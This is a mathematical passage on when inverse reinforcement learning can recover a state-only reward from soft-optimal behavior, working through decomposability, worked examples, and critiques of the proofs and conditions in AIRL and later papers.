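The observer can compare the rewards of only rooms 3 and 4, because they are in the same class and lead to the same class. The graph is also aperiodic, since room 5 has an arrow to itself, so aperiodicity does not let the observer compare all the rewards either when some rooms are not linked.

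A state with no predecessor always breaks the condition if there are other states. For example, a robot might start at a loading dock to which it can never return. It collects the dock's reward whatever it does, so changing that reward by any amount doesn't affect its choices. If the remaining rooms form one linked class, the observer can still recover all their rewards up to a constant, but the dock's reward stays completely unknown.

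An environment with absorbing states, which the agent cannot leave, can satisfy the condition. Suppose the robot starts in a middle room with three buttons. One leads to the left room, one keeps it in the middle, and one leads to the right room. Once it is in the left or right room, every button keeps it there. All three rooms are successors of the middle room, so they are all linked.

Suppose the robot in the middle room goes left with probability 0.6, stays with probability 0.1 and goes right with probability 0.3, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Then V(left) − V(right) = ln 2/0.9 ≈ 0.770. In an absorbing room the robot presses the three buttons with equal probability and collects the same reward forever, so the difference in rewards is 0.1 times the difference in soft values, or about 0.077. The robot goes left twice as often as right for this small difference because it will collect the extra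 reward at every later step. By the formula for r_v, the middle room's reward is about 1.33 below the right room's. The observer needs many separate runs because the robot makes only a few choices in each run before it is stuck.

### A proposed replacement

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's optimal policy, I the identity matrix, and n the number of states. They argue that the reward can be recovered if P − I has rank n − 1. They give an example of a three-state matrix that is decomposable but fails this condition. Two of its states are absorbing, and the middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. They conclude that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover the reward in such an environment.

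If the three transitions from the middle state belong to three deterministic actions, this is the environment of the last example with different probabilities, and the observer can recover the reward from the policy. If instead they are the random outcomes of a single action, behavior contains no information about the reward. The matrix P averages over actions, so it is the same in both cases, and no test on P alone can distinguish them.

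The rank of P − I measures a kind of ordinary connectivity. It equals n − 1 exactly when there is only one group of states in which the agent can end up for good. An environment with two rooms, where the robot switches rooms whichever button it presses, meets this condition even though the robot has no choice that could reveal its preferences.

The mistake arises when the proof averages over actions. It starts from the correct requirement that a change b in a state-only reward must satisfy

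b(s) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s)

for every action a, where f is the resulting difference in soft values. This restricts f because the right-hand side has to be the same for all actions. After averaging over the policy, only one equation per state remains, and any f at all satisfies it for a suitable b. The averaged equation therefore cannot show that f is constant.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the rank condition as necessary and sufficient. They show that large random transition matrices satisfy it with high probability, and infer that disappointing results with learned rewards come from the training algorithm, not the environment. That inference does not follow, because an environment can satisfy the rank condition and still not allow the reward to be recovered.

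They also call decomposability "overly restrictive and not intuitive" and difficult to verify. In deterministic environments it is not overly restrictive, because no weaker condition is enough (Corollary 4). It is, however, difficult to verify when there are too many states to list. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, including simulated robots with continuous states, but Gleave and Toyer report that they could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo robot simulations or Atari games satisfy it.

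### A "stay" action in every state

A designer who controls the environment can make it decomposable by adding an action to every state that leaves the agent where it is. If another action leads from s to s', then s has both itself and s' as successors, so s and s' are linked. Every transition therefore links the states at its two ends, and if the graph is connected, all states form one linked class.

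Fu and colleagues mention this remedy for ergodic environments, in which the agent can keep returning to every state. But because links have no direction, the transition graph only needs to be connected when we ignore the direction of its arrows. A one-way corridor meets this condition if the robot can wait in each room before moving on, even though it can never go back.

This argument works only if the "stay" action is available in every state. In the five-room environment that failed the test, the robot could stay only in room 5. But the original five-room environment passed without any "stay" action, so having one in every state is sufficient but not necessary.

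The remedy also makes the reward easier to compute. The log-odds of moving to s' against staying in s give V(s') − V(s) directly, after multiplication by λ/γ. Once these differences have determined V up to a constant, the formula for r_v with the "stay" action becomes

r(s) = λ log π(stay|s) + (1 − γ) V(s).

A long chain of links can still make the estimate poor. To compare the two ends of a corridor of 50 rooms, the observer has to add up 49 estimated differences. If each log-odds estimate is off by 0.05 in the same direction, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the estimated difference between the soft values at the two ends is off by about 2.7. The formula multiplies that error by 1 − γ, so the estimated difference between the two rewards is off by about 0.27, apart from any error in the "stay" probabilities. A shortcut between distant rooms would shorten the chain and reduce the error, even though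 the environment is decomposable without it.

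## Simple environments where the reward cannot be recovered

The environments that fail the condition are often ordinary. We look at a loop of two rooms, a grid, a room that the robot leaves for good, and a mass pushed along a line. In each of them, the formula δ(s) = c(C(s)) − γ c(N(s)) gives false rewards that fit the observed policy exactly. We then change the transitions to show what behavior those rewards lead to. γ is 0.9 and λ is 1 in every example except the moving mass.

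### A cycle of two states

In Gleave and Toyer's simplest example, the only transitions are from state A to state B and from B to A. No state has both A and B as successors, so {A} and {B} are separate linked classes. If the robot's two rooms worked like this, both buttons would move it to the other room, and it would press each with probability 1/2 whatever its reward.

Raising the soft values of the two rooms by c(A) and c(B) changes the rewards by

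δ(A) = c(A) − 0.9 c(B) and δ(B) = c(B) − 0.9 c(A).

These equations have a solution for any δ(A) and δ(B), so every state-only reward fits. For example, if the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and the observer chooses 1 in A and 0 in B, then c(A) ≈ 0.53 and c(B) ≈ −0.53.

If someone rewires the red button so that it keeps the robot where it is, the environment becomes the running example again. The robot then spends 71 percent of its time in B with the true reward, but only 29 percent with the false reward. The same change that makes the false reward harmful also makes the environment decomposable, which would have let the observer rule that reward out.

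Longer loops behave the same way, and a clock is a common example. Suppose the robot's state is its room and the hour of the day, and at each hour it can choose any room for the next hour. All the rooms at a given hour form one linked class, so there are 24 classes and 24 unknown numbers. The observer can compare two rooms at the same hour but cannot tell whether the robot prefers noon to midnight, which matters only once the robot can choose when to work.

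Fu and colleagues use a slightly larger loop for a different purpose. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The agent then returns to S, earning 1 if it returns from A and −1 if it returns from B. They show that a reward that depends on the action can fit the optimal behavior here and still lead the agent to B once the effects of a and b are swapped. However, a state-only reward cannot be recovered from this environment either. A and B are linked because both follow S, but S is linked only to itself, so the observer cannot compare the reward in S with the rewards in A and B. An error in the reward for S relative to the other two does not change the agent's behavior after the swap, since the agent still spends every second step in S. It would change the behavior if the agent could wait in S, A or B.

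### A checkerboard grid

Gleave and Toyer also describe a grid in which every action moves the agent one cell left, right, up or down. If we color the cells like a checkerboard, all successors of a cell have the opposite color. Cells of the same color are all linked, so there are two linked classes, one for each color. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) mentions graphs of this kind, called bipartite, in which an agent can reach some points only in an odd number of steps and others only in an even number.

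We can add any number x to the reward of every white cell and any number y to that of every black cell without affecting behavior. The soft values then change by (x + γy)/(1 − γ²) in white cells and (y + γx)/(1 − γ²) in black cells. From any given cell, all possible next cells have the same color, so the values of all actions there change by the same amount.

A robot moves on a grid of two rows and two columns, colored like a checkerboard with a white cell at the top left. One action moves the robot to the other cell in its row, and a second moves it to the other cell in its column. The top left cell has reward 1, and the other three have reward 0. From a black cell, the robot moves to the rewarded cell with probability 0.711 and to the other white cell with probability 0.289. From a white cell, it moves to each black cell with probability 1/2.

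Adding 5 to the reward of each black cell raises the soft values of the black cells by about 26.3 and those of the white cells by about 23.7, but the probabilities don't change. Subtracting 5 instead also leaves them unchanged, so the observer has no reason to prefer any one of these three rewards.

Now the robot gets a third action, "stay". Solving the soft Bellman equations again gives the following shares of its time.

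| Reward | "Stay" allowed | Rewarded cell | Two black cells | Other white cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | no | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| True reward | yes | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Black cells +5 | yes | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| Black cells −5 | yes | 99% | 1% | under 1% |

With 5 added to the reward of the black cells, the robot mostly sits in one of them. It is in the rewarded cell far less than 25 percent of the time, which is the rate for a robot that chooses its actions at random. With 5 subtracted, it stays in the rewarded cell more reliably than with the true reward, because leaving a white cell is now penalized. This improvement is luck, because the demonstrations gave no evidence for this error over the opposite one.

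After some changes to the grid, every reward that fits the old behavior still gives the right policy. Rolland and colleagues give a general rule for two demonstrators, and the same reasoning works for one. Every reward that fits the old behavior gives the right policy in a new environment exactly when watching a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. If someone swaps the two original actions, or joins the cells in another pattern where every move still changes color, the observer would learn nothing new about the two colors, so all three rewards still give the same policy. For the same reason, demonstrations from many grids of this kind would not show how the two colors compare.

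The failure occurs only if every move takes the agent to a cell of the other color. The 100-square grid that passed the rank test avoids it because an agent that pushes against the edge stays in place. The successors of an edge cell therefore include both the cell itself and its neighbors of the other color, which links the two classes. One such cell is enough. A diagonal move would also link the classes because it keeps the color.

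The observer can then compare the colors only by how often the agent pushes against the edge. Suppose the agent can do this in only one cell, and the observer's estimate of the log-odds of pushing rather than moving away is off by 0.05. The estimated difference between the soft values of white and black cells is then off by 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. The estimated difference between their rewards is off by 1 + γ times as much, or about 0.11, for every pair of cells of different colors.

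### A start state that the robot never revisits

In the previous section's example, the robot starts at a loading dock and can never return there. Suppose one button takes it from the dock to room A and the other to room B, and it then moves between the rooms as in the running example. The linked classes are {dock} and {A, B}. The true reward is 0 for the dock and A, and 1 for B.

The dock's reward can take any value without affecting behavior, so suppose the observer sets it to 3. Cao and colleagues use this kind of false reward in a proof about finite horizons.

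The error matters once the robot can return. Suppose a new set of three buttons takes the robot from any state to the dock, A or B, one button for each. Since every state now has the same successors, the soft values of any two states differ by exactly as much as their rewards, and the robot goes to a state with probability proportional to exp(0.9 r). With the true reward, it spends 55 percent of its time in B and 22 percent at the dock. With the false reward, it spends 13 percent of its time in B and 81 percent at the dock.

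A way back to the dock helps the observer only if the robot can choose whether to take it. Suppose that each run ends in a charging room, from which every button leads to the dock, as when a simulator starts a new run automatically. The dock now has a predecessor, but it is still linked only to itself. The observer can raise the dock's reward by 3 and lower the charging room's by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 without affecting behavior. The dock's reward can no longer be changed alone without affecting behavior, but it can still take any value if the charging room's reward is adjusted to compensate.

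The robot may also start in one of several places that it doesn't choose. Kang mentions environments with disconnected parts, such as a building whose two wings have no door between them. If the robot starts each run in a random wing and the rooms of each wing are linked, the observer can recover the rewards in each wing up to a separate constant. The constant doesn't affect the robot's behavior within a wing, but if someone later opens a door between the wings, a large enough error in either constant will determine which wing the robot prefers.

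### A point mass driven by force

The next example is the simplest model of a moving robot. A mass on a line has position p and velocity v, and the agent chooses a force u from a limited range, in units that make the mass 1. After a time step of length dt, the new position and velocity are

p' = p + v·dt and v' = v + u·dt.

The force changes the next velocity but not the next position. All successors of a state therefore have the same position, and any function of position is an undetectable value change. Chains of links join all velocities at a given position, because the agent can choose between slightly different next velocities at any speed. There is thus one linked class for each position, and infinitely many in all. (The earlier theorems assumed finitely many states, but the argument that such a change affects no choice does not need that assumption.)

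Suppose the true reward is v, as for a robot that should run forward. The velocity at step t is the distance covered during that step divided by dt, so the discounted total is

Σ γ^t v_t = (1/dt) Σ γ^t (p_{t+1} − p_t).

Since Σ γ^t p_{t+1} equals (Σ γ^t p_t − p₀)/γ, this becomes

Σ γ^t v_t = [(1 − γ)/(γ·dt)] Σ γ^t p_t − p₀/(γ·dt).

The sums converge because a limited force cannot make the position grow exponentially. The last term depends only on where the run starts, which the agent cannot affect. Rewarding velocity is therefore equivalent to rewarding position times (1 − γ)/(γ·dt), which is about 0.20 when γ = 0.99 and dt = 0.05. A robot that receives reward v at each step and one that receives 0.20p choose every force with the same probability, although when standing still the first receives nothing and the second can receive a large reward. The equivalence holds for each possible run,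 so it also applies to an agent with no entropy bonus.

The observer cannot determine the reward difference between any two distinct states of the mass. Two states that match in both their own class and the class they lead to would have the same position and the same next position, and therefore the same velocity, so they would be the same state.

Many changes to the environment do not expose the error. Friction, a slope or a heavier mass changes how the velocity responds to the force, but the next position is still p + v·dt, so the two rewards remain equivalent. An observer could test the inferred reward in all these conditions and find that it works.

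Changing the discount factor does have an effect. If γ falls to 0.9, rewarding 0.20p becomes equivalent to rewarding about 0.09v. The robot still prefers to go forward, but this preference is only one-eleventh as strong as before relative to the entropy bonus, so its choices are much more random.

On a circular track, the two rewards lead to different behavior. Suppose the track is 10 meters long and the position returns to 0 when the robot passes the 10-meter mark. With the velocity reward, the robot keeps running, and at 1 meter per second it earns 1 per step. With the position reward, it would earn about 1 per step on average by running laps at that speed, but about 2 per step by stopping just before the mark. It therefore tries to stop there, where the true reward is zero.

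The order in which a simulator updates the two variables makes little difference. If it computes the new velocity v' first and then moves the mass by v'·dt, the next position p' does depend on the force, but p' − v'·dt equals p whatever the agent does. Functions of p − v·dt are therefore undetectable. The same kind of summation shows that rewarding v is equivalent to rewarding position times (1 − γ)/dt, which is exactly 0.20p.

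### Linear systems

The point mass is a special case of a linear system, whose state is a vector x with n entries and whose next state is

x' = Ax + Bu.

Here the control vector u can take any value, and A and B are fixed matrices. From x, the agent can reach Ax plus any vector in the range of B, the set of all vectors Bu. Two states with a common predecessor therefore differ by a vector in this range. A chain of links adds several such differences, and their sum is also in the range of B, so chains don't link any additional states.

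If every state has a predecessor, which is always true when A is invertible, the linked classes are the parallel sets x + range(B). These sets coincide only if the range of B is the whole space, so the condition fails unless B has full row rank, meaning that its n rows are linearly independent. If some state has no predecessor, B does not have full row rank and the condition also fails. Restricting the controls can only remove links, so it cannot make a failing condition hold.

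Let L be a matrix whose rows form a basis for the row vectors v with vB = 0. Since LB = 0, we have Lx' = LAx for every u, so adding any function h(Lx) to the value is undetectable. This changes the reward by h(Lx) − γ h(LAx). For the point mass, Lx is the position.

Full row rank requires at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm with six joints and a motor at each has twelve state variables (six angles and six angular velocities) but only six controls, so a linear model of it cannot meet this condition. A model in which the motors set the angles directly has only six state variables and can meet it. The condition also holds in Cao and colleagues' example, where the state is a single number whose mean depends on the action, because a one-by-one matrix has full row rank whenever its entry is not zero.

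The requirement is stricter than controllability, which in control theory means that the agent can steer the system from any state to any other in some number of steps. The point mass is controllable because two forces in a row can bring it to any position and velocity, if they are large enough. But the agent chooses one force at a time, and each force affects only the velocity in the next state. Treating two steps as one does not help the observer, because the reward at the middle step depends on the first force, so the combined reward is no longer state-only.

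Rolland and colleagues study an economic model in which the agent also controls only part of the state. A firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity. Investment changes its capital in the next period, but its productivity changes randomly, regardless of what the firm does. In a version with 400 states, they use two demonstrators whose productivity is subject to shocks of different sizes. The resulting system has rank 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant would require rank 799. The reward they infer still predicts the right behavior in a third environment, where the standard deviation of the shocks is 15 times the larger of the first two and the firm still cannot influence its productivity.

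### Nonlinear systems and contacts

*f-IRL* (2020), which presents another method for learning state-only rewards, calls the condition mild and counts all its test environments as satisfying it. The linear result does not settle whether this is true, because real robots are not linear. In a nonlinear system, the sets of successors can be curves that cross at different angles, so chains of links can join states that would belong to separate classes in a linear system.

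However, one part of the point-mass argument does not depend on linearity. If a simulator moves each body by its old velocity times dt, and joints, friction and contacts act only through the velocities, then the next position is p + v·dt however the forces are computed, so any function of the positions is undetectable. If the simulator updates the velocity first, the same is true of any function of p − v·dt. The condition can hold only if the simulator departs from these schemes, such as by pushing overlapping bodies apart directly or taking several internal steps for each action.

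A wall shows how much a contact can help. Suppose that the force stays constant during each time step and that the simulator computes the motion exactly. Then

p' = p + v·dt + ½u·dt² and v' = v + u·dt.

In open space, p' − ½v'·dt is the same for every force, so each linked class consists of the states with a given value of p − ½v·dt. A wall at position P that stops the mass on impact links classes that are separate in open space. When the mass is about to reach the wall at the end of a step, a slightly stronger push makes it hit the wall and stop, while a slightly weaker one leaves it moving just short of the wall. These two outcomes are successors of the same state, so their classes are linked, although p − ½v·dt equals P for the first and about P − ½v·dt for the second.

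The wall links only classes within ½v·dt of P, where v is the top speed of the mass. At 2 meters per second and with dt = 0.05, that distance is 5 centimeters, and the rest of the line is as ambiguous as before. To link the wall with a state at rest one meter away, the mass would have to arrive at 40 meters per second. If the model allows such speeds, every position within one meter is formally linked to the wall, but an observer would hardly ever see the choices that provide the evidence.

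Air resistance that grows with the square of the speed can link neighboring states throughout the space, because it makes the successor curves of different states cross at slightly different angles. But the angles are small when dt is small. Large changes in the soft values then barely alter the choice probabilities, so the observer needs a large record of behavior.

An observer could test this numerically for a particular simulator. They would pick a next state, find several earlier states from which the agent can reach it, and compute for each earlier state the directions in which small changes in the action move the next state. If these directions together span the whole state space, the next state is linked to all the states close to it. If they never span it, as for the point mass, the observer should expect undetectable value changes.

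## Random transitions: why linked states are not enough

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single next state, so an observer can learn from the robot's choices how it values one state against another. When transitions are random, the robot chooses between probability distributions over next states, and the observer learns only how it values one distribution against another. An undetectable value change w must still have the same expected value at the next step under every action, but this now allows w to differ between successors of the same state.

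Decomposability is still necessary. Suppose the states form two or more linked classes, and let w be constant on each class but not across all states. All possible successors of a state, under all actions, are 1-step linked to one another and so lie in one class. The expected value of w at the next state is therefore its value on that class, whatever the agent does. K thus has at least one dimension for each linked class. The false rewards that Cao and colleagues build for non-decomposable environments also work with random transitions.

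With random transitions, however, K can have more dimensions than there are linked classes. In the earlier example, a robot moves between two rooms in changing weather. If either kind of weather can follow the other, all four combinations of room and weather can follow any state, so they are all linked, but the observer still cannot tell whether the robot prefers sun or rain.

### The step that needs determinism

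In Theorem 5.1, Fu and colleagues state that a learned state-only reward is disentangled if it gives the optimal policy in one environment and that environment is decomposable. A disentangled reward gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition kernel. The theorem does not require deterministic transitions.

The proof considers two state-only rewards, r and r', that give the same soft-optimal policy. Their Q-functions then differ by some function f of the state, so that Q' = Q − f. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equations gives

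r'(s) − r(s) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s)

for every state s and action a, which is correct for any transition kernel. The proof then concludes that f has the same value at all successors of s. In a deterministic environment this follows, because the sum is just the value of f at the one successor of each action. With random transitions, the equation requires only that the average of f over next states is the same for every action. The rest of the proof uses links to show that f is constant everywhere, and it depends on this step.

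Lemma B.1 in the same appendix, on splitting a sum of a function of s and a function of s', does not fill the gap. It also holds with random transitions, but it requires an equation that holds for each possible transition from s to s', and the equation in Theorem 5.1 holds only on average over s'. Fu and colleagues do assume deterministic transitions in Theorem C.1, their result on what AIRL recovers, and Gleave and Toyer make the same assumption in their version of it.

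Cao and colleagues criticize the theorem for not stating precisely what role the choice of actions plays, and note that its conditions are not sufficient under some interpretations. When transitions are random, the theorem is false under every reading of the definition of a link, as the following examples show.

### Linked states with unknown rewards

Cao and colleagues give the shortest counterexample, an environment with only one action, where every transition is possible. All states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so an observer learns nothing about its reward. We could rule this case out by requiring that two different actions lead to the two states of a link.

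That requirement does not rule out an example from Kim and colleagues, in which the agent has several actions but each leads to every one of the n states with probability 1/n. Any two states are linked under every reading of the term. The reward is c in all states but one, where it is c + 10. The agent reaches the better state equally often whatever it does, so its choices affect only its entropy bonus, and it takes all actions with equal probability. It would do the same with any other state-only reward, including a constant one. K therefore contains every function of the state, and all n reward values remain unknown.

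Kim and colleagues use this example to correct a common mistake about soft-optimal behavior. The mistake is to treat the probability of a whole run as proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. This formula is correct when transitions are deterministic. In the uniform environment, without discounting, it would make a run about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely for each additional visit to the better state, although the agent cannot cause these visits. Kim and colleagues leave a general treatment of random transitions to future work.

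Partial control can leave part of the reward unknown. Suppose the robot has three rooms, and its two buttons have the same effects in every room:

| Button | Next room is A | Next room is B | Next room is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| green | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

All three rooms are linked, because either button can lead from any room to any room. The two rows differ by (1/3, −1/3, 0), so an undetectable value change must be the same in A and B but can be anything in C.

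Let the true reward be 1 in A and 0 in B and C, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In every room, the robot presses red with probability 0.574, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.3. From this, the observer can calculate that V(A) − V(B) = 0.3/(0.9 × 1/3) = 1. The rewards of A and B also differ by 1, because the robot has the same options in both rooms. But the robot enters C with probability 1/3 whatever it does, so a reward of 2 for C, or any other number, would fit its behavior equally well.

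This error matters if someone installs three reliable buttons, one for each room. With the true reward, the robot then spends 55 percent of its time in A and 22 percent in C, but with a reward of 2 for C, it spends 26 percent in A and 64 percent in C.

The reward of C can vary on its own here because the chance of entering C is also the same from every room. Suppose instead that the chance is p(s), which depends on the current room but not on the button. Raising the soft value of C by c then changes the reward of C by c(1 − γp(C)) and that of each other room s by −γc p(s). If p is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, the rewards of A and B change by −0.45c and −0.09c. The robot chooses between A and B at every step, but the observer can no longer compare their rewards, because a high reward in A could be compensation for the risk of ending up in C.

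### As many independent outcomes as successors

Cao and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a condition. Each action a in a state s produces a distribution T(·|s,a) over next states. For every s, the number of linearly independent distributions among these must equal the number of states that can follow s. Under this condition, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the environment is decomposable.

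To see why, let w be an undetectable value change, and let c be its expected value at the next step from state s, which is the same for every action. Then w − c has expected value zero under every action. If there are as many independent distributions as possible successors, only the zero function on the successors has this property, so w equals c at every successor of s, as the proof of Theorem 5.1 requires. The argument about chains of links then works as in a deterministic environment, and the number of unknowns in the reward is again the number of linked classes.

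Cao and colleagues express the same idea through weighted combinations of actions. Suppose the robot has slippery wheels. The red button takes it to the left room with probability 0.8 and to the right room with probability 0.2, while green gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Taking 1.4 times the red distribution and subtracting 0.4 times the green one gives

1.4 × (0.8, 0.2) − 0.4 × (0.3, 0.7) = (1, 0),

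which is the distribution of a button that always leads to the left room. No robot can press a button −0.4 times, but the observer can combine the equations in this way. The slipping does make the evidence weaker. The two buttons shift a probability of only 0.5 between the rooms, so the log-odds are half as large as with reliable buttons, and the observer needs about four times as many choices for the same precision.

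The noisy 100-square grid of Rolland and colleagues meets the condition whenever the agent has some control. An interior square has four possible successors, and each of the four actions makes a different one more likely. At the edge, the agent can also stay in place, and pushing against the edge makes that more likely. The room whose buttons cannot change the probability of reaching C fails the condition because it has three successors but only two distributions over them. Adding a third button that leads to each room with probability 1/3 would not help, since its distribution is the average of the other two.

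### Why two actions can be enough

The condition is hard to meet when each state can lead to many states. If every state can follow every other, it requires at least as many actions as states. But an observer can often recover the reward with far fewer actions, because different states can provide different evidence.

Suppose again that the robot has three rooms and two buttons. Red now keeps it in its current room with probability 1/2 and takes it to each of the other rooms with probability 1/4. Green leads to each room with probability 1/3. Every room has three successors and only two distributions, so Cao and colleagues' condition fails. For any function w, the difference between its expected values under red and green in room s is

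w(s)/4 − [w(A) + w(B) + w(C)]/12,

which is one quarter of the difference between w(s) and the average of w over the three rooms. If this is zero in every room, w is constant. The exact condition therefore holds, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant.

In this environment, the log-odds of red in a room are γ/(4λ) times the amount by which the room's soft value exceeds the average, so each room gives a different comparison. In the environment where C's reward is unknown, all three rooms give the same comparison, between A and B.

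Both environments have three rooms, two buttons, and a positive probability for every transition under either button. They differ only in the sizes of those probabilities. So with random transitions, no condition based only on which transitions are possible can be exact, however we define a link.

Environments like the second one are typical when the transition probabilities are dense, meaning that none of them is zero. With two actions, the exact condition is that ΔT, the difference between their transition matrices, has rank n − 1. This holds whenever deleting one row and one column of ΔT leaves a matrix with a nonzero determinant. That determinant is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, and it is nonzero for the n-room version of the last example, so it can be zero only on a set of transition probabilities with zero volume. The exact condition therefore holds with probability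 one if we draw two dense transition matrices from a continuous distribution.

Rolland and colleagues' experiments agree with this kind of calculation. They generated environments with 18 states and five actions from 100 random seeds, and their rank condition for two demonstrators held for every seed. Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL on random transition matrices with 16 states and four actions. If those matrices were dense, the reward was almost certainly recoverable, although the proof of Theorem 5.1 does not show this.

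When many transition probabilities are zero, two actions may not be enough, whatever the other probabilities are. Suppose that rooms 1, 2 and 3 lead only to rooms 1 and 2, while room 4 can lead to all four. Room 4 links all the rooms, but with two actions, rooms 1, 2 and 3 can reveal only the difference between the soft values of rooms 1 and 2. Room 4 adds one more equation. Two equations for four soft values leave at least two degrees of freedom.

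Even where the exact condition holds, the actions may affect the next state too little for the observer to learn much. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two demonstrators both earn 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by β. For any β above zero, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, even when the reward is allowed to depend on the action. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy from the second environment is enough.

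But when β is small, both demonstrators are also close to optimal under a wrong reward. In a third environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, and in state 1 one action leads to state 0 while the other keeps the agent there. An agent that optimizes the wrong reward in this environment falls about 4.81 short of the best achievable value under the true reward. With β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the demonstrator in the second environment takes the special action in state 0 with probability 0.498, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

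### The rank condition of Zhang and co-authors

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues proposed a condition that does allow for random transitions, rank(P − I) = n − 1, where P is the policy-averaged matrix. They use the same condition in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The two papers make different assumptions about the demonstrator. *Rethinking* assumes that it maximizes discounted reward without an entropy bonus, and argues that a learner with an entropy bonus recovers a reward with an unwanted extra term, γλ times the expected value of log π(a'|s') at the next step. This term appears because only the learner has the bonus. If the demonstrator has the same bonus, the term occurs in both Q-functions and cancels, which leaves Fu and colleagues' equation.

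*On Reward Transferability* defines a soft-optimal policy in its background section, but its theorem uses a policy that always takes the single best action. The paper states that two rewards give the same policy exactly when their Q-functions differ by a function of the state. This is true of soft-optimal policies but not of policies that always take the best action, because they choose that action equally often whether it is better by 1 or by 5. Since the proof relies on this relation between the Q-functions, soft-optimal demonstrators are the natural case in which to test the condition.

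The proof also has a problem with the discount factor. It begins with the condition that γP − I has rank n − 1, but for γ below 1 this matrix always has rank n. (The earlier count of unknowns relied on the same fact.) The paper therefore lets γ approach 1 and works with P − I. It then solves (γP − I)f = 0 and finds that f approaches a constant, but it needs to solve (γP − I)f = b, where b is the unknown difference between the two rewards. Setting b to zero assumes that the rewards are equal, which is nearly what the theorem is supposed to prove.

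A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so the rank of P − I depends only on which transitions are possible. The same is true of links, so neither test can be exact. The following table compares the two tests with the number of unknowns in the reward. A value of 1 means that only the usual constant is missing.

| Environment | All states linked | Rank of P − I is n − 1 | Unknowns in the reward |
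|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, every button switches rooms | no | yes | 2 |
| Middle room with a separate action to each of three rooms, outer rooms absorbing | yes | no | 1 |
| The same three rooms, but chance alone picks the next room | yes | no | 3 |
| Three rooms, buttons do not affect the chance of entering C | yes | yes | 2 |
| Three rooms, red favors staying, green is uniform | yes | yes | 1 |
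| n rooms, every action uniform | yes | yes | n |

The second and third rows show the two readings of Zhang and colleagues' counterexample to decomposability. If the robot itself chooses the next room, its choices produce their matrix, with its three probabilities of 1/3, only when the three soft values are equal. The three rewards are then also equal, so the observer learns the reward up to a constant.

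P cannot distinguish these two rows, because averaging over actions removes the differences that carry the information. The same happens in larger environments. Suppose there are n rooms and n buttons, and button j always leads to room j. If all rooms have the same reward, the robot presses every button equally often, so every entry of P is 1/n. Kim and colleagues' uniform environment has exactly the same P, and both environments pass the rank test. But equal choice probabilities prove that the rewards are equal only in the environment with reliable buttons; in the uniform environment, they are compatible with any state-only reward.

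### What the random-matrix argument shows

*On Reward Transferability* also argues that large environments almost always satisfy the rank condition. It models each row of P as n independent exponential random numbers divided by their sum, which makes every list of probabilities equally likely. One singular value of P − I is zero and, for large n, all the others are with high probability within about n^(−1/4) of 1. Zhang and colleagues confirm this pattern in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They extend the result to environments where obstacles rule out some transitions, as long as the obstacles affect few states. In a simulated maze, wider barriers move the singular values further from 1.

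The result describes P well but gives little information about the reward. In this model, each entry of P is 1/n plus a random deviation, and the deviations largely cancel when P multiplies a vector. The largest singular value of the difference between P and the matrix with all entries 1/n is about 2/√n, or 0.07 for 900 states. If P were exactly that uniform matrix, P − I would have one singular value of 0 and n − 1 singular values of 1. A large random P therefore closely resembles the transition matrix of Kim and colleagues' environment, where no state-only reward can be recovered.

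We can draw an independent random matrix from the same model for each of two actions. The exact condition then holds with probability one. But the choice of action typically changes the expected next value by only about √(2/n) times the standard deviation of the soft values across states. With 900 states, a standard deviation of 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the log-odds in a typical state are about 0.04, so the agent takes its preferred action about 51 percent of the time. The observer would need roughly 2,200 choices in each of the 900 states before the standard error of the estimated probability was as small as its difference from 50 percent. With 2,500 states the preference is even weaker, although the singular values of P − I are closer to 1.

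## Finite horizons: reachability and cycle lengths

In the examples so far, the run never ends, so the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities each time it visits a state. If the run ends after a known number of decisions, these probabilities also depend on how many decisions are left. The reward does not change, so each stage gives the observer new equations in the same unknowns.

Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, each with two actions. In A, one action leads to B and the other to C. In B both actions lead to A, and in C both lead to B. B and C are linked because both follow A, but A is linked only to itself, so without a deadline a state-only reward still has two unknown numbers. Suppose the true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A and C, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and the agent receives no reward after its last decision. In A, the agent then chooses B with the following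 probabilities.

| Decisions left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.500 | 0.711 | 0.522 | 0.630 | 0.595 | 0.598 |

With one decision left, the agent will collect nothing at its next state, so it has no preference. With two left, it will collect one more reward, in B or in C, and the log-odds of B are 0.9 [r(B) − r(C)]. With three left, it will collect the rewards of either B and then A, or C and then B, so the log-odds are

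0.9 [r(B) − r(C)] + 0.81 [r(A) − r(B)].

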